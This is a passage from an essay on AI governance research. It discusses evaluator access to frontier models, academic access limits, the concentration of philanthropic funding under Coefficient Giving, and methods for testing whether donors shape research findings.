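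METR's reports give little sign that these ties have made it lenient. It called Anthropic's evidence inadequate in May, and in November it said the company might have passed a warning threshold. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because although companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence have pledged to work with outside evaluators, METR can't make a company keep giving it access. An evaluator that expects to need access again has a reason to be careful about what it criticizes, even if nobody has threatened it.

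Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might escape human control, so it is too early to speak of "verifying" that a company is safe. In her view, standards can develop only if many researchers can examine and debate the evidence. METR's November report illustrates her point, since METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check, but said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other companies how to go faster. That is a real danger if one believes, as Amodei does, that the industry should slow down, but a company that only wanted to protect its lead would say the same thing.

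Redactions on this scale are avoidable. Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR examine their most capable internal models, including the models' full written reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where it notes otherwise. Comparing several companies in one report may make it harder for any of them to withhold what its rivals have disclosed.

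### What a university researcher can get

Most academics have the same access to AI models as ordinary customers. They can send questions to a released model and record its answers, and OpenAI and Anthropic give some of them free credit to do so. They generally cannot test unreleased models, switch off safeguards, read a model's full reasoning or learn what data it was trained on.

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) explains what researchers may miss if they can only ask a model questions. With access to the weights, they can follow the model's internal calculations, search systematically for inputs that make it fail, and retrain it to see whether a suppressed ability returns. The paper also calls for access to documents about how a company built and tested its model, which a lawyer or political scientist might find more useful than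 the weights.

Even ordinary testing can put researchers at risk of suspension or a lawsuit. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre and colleagues, 2024) warned that companies' rules against misuse discouraged honest research, because trying to make a model misbehave in a test can look like misuse. The paper asked companies to promise not to sue or suspend researchers who follow agreed rules. A doctoral student who loses an account halfway through a project has few of the remedies available to a government institute.

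University researchers can do much more with models whose weights are public, such as those from Meta and DeepSeek. They can study such a model's internals, remove its safeguards and let another laboratory repeat the experiment, which is difficult with a commercial model that its owner may change or retire. This access is enough for much technical AI governance research, including work on watermarks and on whether safeguards survive retraining. But it does not show how Google or OpenAI supervises its own unreleased models.

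An academic needs a company's invitation to get that access. The three outside groups that studied some 250,000 conversations with Claude had one, and Anton Korinek went further by taking leave from his university to join Anthropic. But companies choose whom to invite, and they may pass over a professor who has criticised them. The EU's AI Act offers a possible alternative, because it allows the European Commission to demand access to a general-purpose model for evaluation and to appoint independent experts to carry it out. An academic appointed this way would depend on the Commission for access rather than on the company.

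### What would settle the disagreement

Access can produce an interesting finding without making any difference to policy. In a simple model, a regulator should adopt a rule when

p × H > C

where p is the probability that a danger is real, H the harm the rule would then prevent, and C the cost of the rule. New evidence changes the decision only if it moves p across C / H. If the harm would be ten times the cost, that point is 10%. A report that raises p from 30% to 60% is alarming, but the rule was already worth adopting. A report that raises it from 5% to 15% changes the answer.

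METR's November findings may be another alarming report that changes few decisions. NPR reports that they prompted some calls for new regulation, and Mowshowitz (2026) says in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that they persuaded many readers to expect faster progress. But he adds that they matched what OpenAI and Anthropic had been saying, and Amodei had already called for a slowdown in September. No government is known to have adopted or dropped a rule because of them. The report is only a month old, so this is weak evidence against the value of access.

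The assessments at OpenAI could provide a better test of whether governance research needs access to AI companies. Before Apollo and Transluce publish, someone could ask a panel of officials and forecasters to predict the findings from public information alone and to say which rules they would support. After reading the reports, the panelists would answer the question about rules again. If they had predicted the findings well and kept their views on policy, that would support Wallsten's position. If several of them changed their minds about a rule, it would be hard to argue that governance research can do without access.

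Redactions need a separate test. OpenAI's safety committee, which will have Transluce's complete report, could show it in confidence to one group of specialists and give the public version to a similar group. Both groups would estimate how likely OpenAI's tests are to miss a deceptive model. If their estimates differed greatly, that would show that the redactions had misled the public, even if every published sentence was true.

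Reviewers could also test Wallsten's side by collecting strategic papers on AI competition from 2023 to 2025, all written without private data, and checking their assumptions against what companies have since disclosed. A paper that assumed that only human researchers drive progress would need revision now that Anthropic says Claude leads about a quarter of its research and development. If the main conclusions of most papers still held after such corrections, scholars could leave the internal records to evaluators.

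## Whether dependence on a few funders distorts the research

Researchers outside governments and AI companies usually depend on donations, and much of that money comes through one organisation, Coefficient Giving, which was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, pays for most of the grants it recommends. Coefficient Giving has supported FHI, GovAI, CSET, RAND's AI programme and Horizon. A researcher who moves from a university to a think tank and then to an independent institute may therefore have had the same donor in all three jobs.

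### Who pays

The field's first very large grant was the $55 million over five years that launched CSET in January 2019. Inside Philanthropy's *Important But Neglected* put the foundation's total giving on AI risk at just over $110 million that March, so CSET accounted for about half of it. CSET received another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records $11.5 million over two years for IAPS, about ten times as much per year as the institute's grant from Jaan Tallinn.

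Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* reports commitments of $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and projects more than $1 billion in 2026. These totals cover technical safety research, security and efforts to bring people into the field. Nobody seems to have published a separate figure for governance research. One recent grant gives $68 million over three years to Epoch AI, whose data on chips and computing power many governance papers use.

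The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, compares the main donors across AI safety as a whole. Its figures are partly guesses, and its estimate for Coefficient Giving in 2025 is higher than the organisation's own.

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Source of the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion | Mainly Moskovitz and Tuna |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million | Donors it advises |
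| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million | Its stake in OpenAI |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million | A Swiss non-profit that also invests |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million | Jaan Tallinn |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million | Eric and Wendy Schmidt |

Counting the smaller funds on the same list, Coefficient Giving supplied a little over 70% of this money in 2025 and will supply about 56% in 2026. Economists often summarise concentration as an effective number of suppliers,

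n = 1 / (s₁² + s₂² + …)

where each s is one funder's share of the total. Ten equal funders would give n = 10. The donors to AI safety give about 1.8 for 2025 and 2.6 for 2026, so the field is becoming less concentrated but still has the equivalent of fewer than three equal donors.

The share depends on what counts as AI safety. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) estimates that philanthropists gave $9 billion to $15 billion for climate work in 2023, roughly 20 times what they gave for AI safety and security in 2024. That implies an AI total of $450 million to $750 million, and $168 million would be well under half of it. Other foundations pay for work that the bulletin leaves out. In October 2025 a group that included the MacArthur and Ford foundations announced Humanity AI, a five-year, $500 million programme on subjects including AI's effects on work,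 democracy and culture.

Public research councils have paid for some of this work. Britain's research councils put £31 million into Responsible AI UK in 2023, and America's National Science Foundation ran a $20 million programme on safe AI systems with help from Open Philanthropy. It is harder to show how little such councils have spent on AI governance in the narrower sense, or why. The Australian grant data suggest that mixed proposals do badly with them. Muehlhauser thought few people shared his focus because the issues were speculative and lay beyond most organisations' planning horizon, and the same reasons may apply to research councils. But nobody has counted how many governance researchers applied to a research council and were turned down.

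### What the largest donor was looking for

Muehlhauser listed 37 grants made between 2015 and 2020 that were at least partly for AI governance, and guessed that 22 went almost entirely to it. He was interested in "transformative AI", meaning software that would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. His main difficulty was that he often could not tell whether a policy would help or do harm. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might shift development to countries with lower safety standards.

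He used an example to show the effect of this uncertainty. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise achieves nothing. Its expected value is 40 units. If it also has a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm, its expected value falls to 20 units, and each unit costs twice as much. A donor who reasons this way will prefer research, training and advice to campaigns for a particular law, which helps to explain why the field ended up with so many more researchers than advocates.

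*Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*, Open Philanthropy's public explanation of the CSET grant, shows the same caution. It lists among the risks that CSET would draw attention to AI too early and provoke harmful regulation. This is good evidence against the charge that the foundation created CSET to campaign for regulation. By 2023, however, Muehlhauser had come to support some policies, and when a donor this large changes its mind, much of a field's funding can shift.

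The explanation also shows how much depended on a few people. Open Philanthropy wrote that it would have to reconsider its support if Jason Matheny left. He left for the White House in March 2021, but the foundation gave CSET the $38.9 million five months later. Muehlhauser, who had investigated the original grant, later recommended Open Philanthropy's first gift to RAND under Matheny. Backing a director they trusted let the foundation's staff act quickly, but misjudging him would have affected two of the field's largest programmes.

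Decisions have since become faster. Coefficient Giving says that a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides its investigator, and that it approved $10 million for a new mathematics institute 12 days after the first conversation. This is a great improvement on Oxford's 308 emails, but it also gives colleagues fewer chances to object.

### When a donor disappears

The clearest harm from concentrated funding came in November 2022, when Sam Bankman-Fried's cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed. His FTX Future Fund had opened that February with plans to give away between $100 million and $1 billion in its first year, and by the summer it had committed more than $130 million, partly to work on AI. After the collapse, the fund's staff resigned and warned that it would be unable to honour many of its grants. Some recipients also had to worry that they might have to return money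 they had already received. Effective Ventures, then GovAI's fiscal sponsor, later agreed to return $26.8 million to the exchange's creditors.

Open Philanthropy invited applications from researchers who had lost their grants. This helped, but it left the field more dependent on the remaining donor.

An organisation can estimate its own exposure. If one donor supplies a fraction f of its income and it holds reserves worth m months of spending, then losing that donor leaves it

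m / f

months before the money runs out, provided that its other income and its spending stay the same. With a year's reserves, an institute that gets 80% of its income from one donor has 15 months to find another. At 40% it has 30 months, and at TechCongress's limit of 20% it has five years.

Several donors can also lose money together. According to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026), the next large increase in donations depends on two companies' stock market listings. Institutes might then have dozens of new donors whose wealth rises and falls with the price of AI shares. In the formula, f should therefore be the share of income that would disappear in the same event, even if that income comes from twenty donors.

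### How donors influence the choice of questions

Coefficient Giving is open about what it will fund. Its *Request for Proposals* on AI governance, which closed in January 2026, covered technical governance, policy, law, company rules, international agreements and strategy, but excluded work without major relevance to a global catastrophe. It told applicants that familiarity with the funder's outlook would probably improve their chances, but also that many strong applicants would disagree with the funder's staff.

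Donors are entitled to set priorities, and a researcher who studies automated welfare decisions can seek funding elsewhere, but a field with one dominant donor may start to treat that donor's priorities as the only important questions. A doctoral student choosing a topic in 2024 could see that work on limiting computing power led to jobs at half a dozen institutes. She would have had to be very committed to another subject to choose it if none of those institutes could get it funded.

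The donor's influence has probably grown since Coefficient Giving closed the request to give staff more time to identify gaps and recruit people to fill them. A May 2026 post by its staff, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, describes how they find a gap, look for a founder and help start the organisation. Their examples include a scorecard for AI companies, more independent auditors and technology for verifying agreements. These projects are sensible, and some would fill gaps that Reuel and colleagues identified, but the funder now chooses the question before a researcher is involved.

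Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) warns against funders believing they have all the answers and treating grantees "almost like subcontractors". It argues that a funder that pays for any sufficiently good proposal is more open to what grantees know, and adds that Coefficient Giving wants to keep some of that openness while starting larger projects.

Politics also narrows what gets funded. In its 2025 appeal for more donors, Coefficient Giving said that some conservative groups capable of useful work on AI policy might not suit Good Ventures. It didn't name the groups or say how many there were. Still, this is an unusually direct admission that the field's main donor passes over work its own advisers think is worth funding. In July 2026 the organisation put Caleb Watney, who had previously worked at both the Progressive Policy Institute and the free-market Mercatus Center,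 in charge of its American AI policy grants, according to Coefficient Giving's *Introducing Our New Managing Director of Public Policy, Caleb Watney* (2026). His range of contacts may help, but he also co-founded a think tank that the funder supported, so he comes from the same network.

### What researchers leave out

Researchers working on an approved topic can also soften conclusions that might offend a donor. This is hard to detect, and the public evidence is mostly personal accounts. The best known concerns *Democratising Risk* (2021), in which Carla Cremer, the former FHI researcher, and Luke Kemp of Cambridge criticised how scholars close to effective altruism studied human extinction. Cremer wrote that, before they published the paper, some senior scholars privately warned them that they could lose funding if they criticised the movement's central figures.

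Her account shows that experienced people feared retaliation, but not that any donor would have retaliated. In 2023 Open Philanthropy offered $225,000 in prizes for essays that might change its views on AI. One winning essay argued from interest rates that financial markets did not expect very powerful AI soon, a view most of the foundation's AI staff did not share. Awarding that prize is a reasonable sign that the foundation was open to arguments about forecasts, but weaker evidence that it was open to criticism of its own conduct, the kind of criticism that worried Cremer's colleagues.

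Funders can make such fears worse by not explaining rejections. Coefficient Giving expected so many unsuccessful applicants to its governance programme that it planned to give most of them no feedback. An applicant who had recently criticised it and was rejected without feedback would not know whether the criticism had affected the decision.

A list experiment could measure self-censorship without asking anyone to admit to it. Half the researchers surveyed see four harmless statements, such as "I have changed the title of a paper", and report only how many are true of them. The other half see the same four and a fifth: "I have softened a finding because of how a funder might react." If the first group averages 1.9 true statements and the second 2.1, about 20% of researchers have softened a finding for this reason. Nobody appears to have run this survey in AI governance.

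### Distrust in Washington

Politicians may suspect donors of influencing research even when they haven't. Press criticism of Horizon's fellows in October 2023 soon spread to RAND. That December, Politico reported that RAND had helped draft President Biden's executive order on AI in the same year that Open Philanthropy gave it $16 million. RAND confirmed that its staff had helped. The same week, Republican and Democratic leaders of the House science committee wrote to NIST, the standards agency, about its plans to fund outside research on AI safety. They complained that findings in the field were "often self-referential" and lacked proper outside criticism. The letter did not name RAND, but the press connected it to RAND.

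The committee complained about quality, which an institute can address with better peer review. The attacks of September 2026 were broader. After several AI company leaders called for slower development, the Defense Department posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", as *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reported. David Sacks, formerly the president's main adviser on AI, spoke of a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of linked organisations that wanted tougher rules. *Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz's 'effective altruism' network tied to AI regulation push* (Mizell, 2026), published by Fox News, carried critics' claims of a coordinated campaign. Two days later the Washington Examiner published *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells* (Crozier, 2026).

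The critics are right that many of these groups share a donor, and Coefficient Giving publishes much of the evidence. But common funding does not prove that the groups coordinate what they say. The administration also had other reasons to object, including fears of losing ground to China and of a fall in AI shares (Forlini, 2026, *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain*). Officials with those concerns would probably have opposed a slowdown whoever funded the research, but the shared donor gave them an easy way to dismiss it.

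The attacks don't seem to have persuaded the public. Forlini cites a poll in which 63% of Americans thought AI posed at least a moderate risk of destroying humanity. But the views of a few dozen officials and congressional aides can matter more to a policy institute than public opinion.

Coefficient Giving largely accepts the point about trust. It says that money is less interchangeable in policy than in other kinds of charity, because a group's donors affect who will listen to it. It wants conservative groups to have recognisably conservative donors, and European groups to have European ones. Many of its main grantees also want to keep any single donor below half of their income. If a grantee limits one donor to a share c, each dollar from elsewhere lets it accept another

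c / (1 − c)

dollars from that donor. With a limit of one half, an outside dollar brings in another dollar. With TechCongress's limit of one fifth, it brings in only 25 cents, so the stricter rule protects an institute better but makes it much harder to grow.

Diversifying beyond Coefficient Giving (CG) has been slow because, as the staff post from May 2026 puts it, "non-CG money is scarcer than CG money". Some of the new donors also take CG's advice. CG advises more than 20 individuals who give to AI safety, and across all its causes it directed over $200 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2025. An institute could therefore have three donors who are all advised by CG, which would make its funding look more diverse more than it would widen its choice of research questions.

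### Money from technology companies

Company money deserves the same scrutiny, and there is stronger evidence that it can lead to a researcher losing a job. In June 2017 Barry Lynn, who ran a programme on monopolies at the think tank New America, published a statement praising the European Union's fine on Google. Google and the family of its former chief executive, Eric Schmidt, had given New America about $21 million since 1999. Within about two months Lynn and his team had to leave. New America's president denied that Google was the reason and blamed Lynn's lack of openness with colleagues, but she had earlier emailed him that he was putting the institution at risk. His team set up its own institute and continued its work there.

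Academics also receive a good deal of this money. In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla looked at computer scientists at four leading North American universities and found that large technology companies had supported more than half of those whose funding they could trace. *Google Academics Inc.* (2017), by the watchdog Campaign for Accountability, identified 329 papers on policy questions important to Google whose authors had a financial tie to the company. About two thirds of the papers did not disclose it. One of the watchdog's donors was Oracle, which was suing Google at the time. Both studies show that the ties are common, but neither compares the papers' conclusions with those of similar researchers who had no such ties.

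Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft founded the Partnership on AI in 2016. Wallsten thinks that bodies of this kind drift towards consensus, but in 2019 the partnership published a blunt report on the software that American courts use to predict whether a defendant will reoffend. It concluded that courts should not rely on this software alone to keep anyone in jail, and noted that the report did not represent the view of any particular member. The founders were not the main sellers of that software, however, so an equally blunt report on their own products would be better evidence of independence.

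AI companies now spend far more on elections than most governance institutes spend in total. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) counts over $180 million from AI companies, executives and investors for political groups before the 2026 midterms, about fifteen times what GovAI spent in 2025. An institute that worries about appearing to depend on Moskovitz has to weigh that concern against the risk of leaving the subject to people with much more direct financial interests.

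Philanthropic money is also hard to separate from company money. When Anthropic announced its first funding round in 2021, it named Tallinn as the lead investor and listed Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt and the Center for Emerging Risk Research (now Macroscopic) among the others. Four of the six largest funders in the table therefore either invested in Anthropic themselves or have a founder or main donor who did, and a fifth owns part of OpenAI. Some of the Anthropic investors may have since sold or given away their shares. Muehlhauser also sat on Anthropic's board until 2024. None of this shows that anyone protected Anthropic, but an institute assessing the company's safety claims should tell its readers about these ties.

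### How well the protections work

The strongest legal protection is a gift the donor cannot take back, such as Meta's trust for its Oversight Board. The board has overturned Meta's decisions in most of the cases it has judged, so its members evidently do not feel obliged to please the company. The trust protects the board's income for as long as the capital lasts, but not its influence, because Meta still decides what to do with the board's broader advice. In January 2025 Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and relaxed its rules on hateful speech, and the board later criticised it for acting hastily.

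The Ada Lovelace Institute relies on the Nuffield Foundation, which the carmaker William Morris, Lord Nuffield, endowed in 1943 with shares in his company. In 2018 the foundation committed £5 million over five years to start the institute. Because Nuffield's wealth did not come from computing, it is difficult to claim that the institute's donor profits from particular findings about AI. The institute remains part of the foundation, though, so it still depends on one organisation's trustees. This arrangement costs much less than Wallsten's proposed $250 million endowment, but it requires a rich and patient foundation.

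AI Now, GovAI and IAPS refuse company money, which removes the most obvious conflict of interest. But their donors could still own shares in the companies they study, and refusing company money can make an institute more dependent on the few philanthropists who remain. Such a policy would be more useful if it also covered donors' large personal shareholdings in those companies, at least by requiring disclosure.

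Public lists of donors cost almost nothing and help outsiders find such conflicts, but they are incomplete. The bulletin's estimate for Coefficient Giving is based on its public grants, because nobody outside knows the total of the unpublished ones. Donor lists also don't show what an institute declined to study. To show that, the institute would have to publish the proposals its donors rejected, which few institutes would want to do while still asking those donors for money.

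### Do findings follow the money?

In medicine, researchers have tested this directly. *Industry Sponsorship and Research Outcome* (2017), a review by Andreas Lundh and colleagues, combined 75 papers that compared company-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The company-funded studies reported favourable results 27% more often and reached favourable conclusions 34% more often.

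There appears to be no equivalent for AI governance. The nearest may be *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026), by Joseph Bak-Coleman and colleagues. About half of the papers they examined in leading journals had authors with ties to industry, mostly undisclosed, and those papers focused less on the effects of how the platforms work. This difference concerns the choice of research questions, where influence may be most common and hardest to notice in any single paper.

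Investigators comparing AI governance papers by funder would have to start with questions on which donors have known preferences, such as whether governments should restrict the release of model weights, whether developers should need a licence, and whether companies' safety tests are adequate. Reviewers would read each paper with the names and acknowledgements removed and record its conclusion. If 60% of papers funded by one group of donors favoured restrictions and 45% of other papers did, the investigators would need about 175 papers of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

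A gap would not prove that the money changed anyone's mind, because donors choose people they already agree with. Investigators could separate the effect of that selection from the effect of the money by looking at what the same researchers wrote before their first grant. If 57% of the funded group had favoured restrictions before they received any money, at most three of the fifteen points could be due to a change in their views. The rest would reflect whom the donors had chosen. Selection would still distort the literature as a whole, but the remedy would be more donors with different opinions, not stricter rules for the researchers.

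The collapse of FTX in November 2022 offers another test, because it cut off funding for reasons unrelated to anyone's findings. A study could compare what FTX's AI grantees wrote before and after with the work of similar researchers who had other donors. If the grantees who then got funding from Open Philanthropy shifted towards its preferred topics, and the researchers with other donors did not, that would be good evidence that donors influence which questions researchers study.
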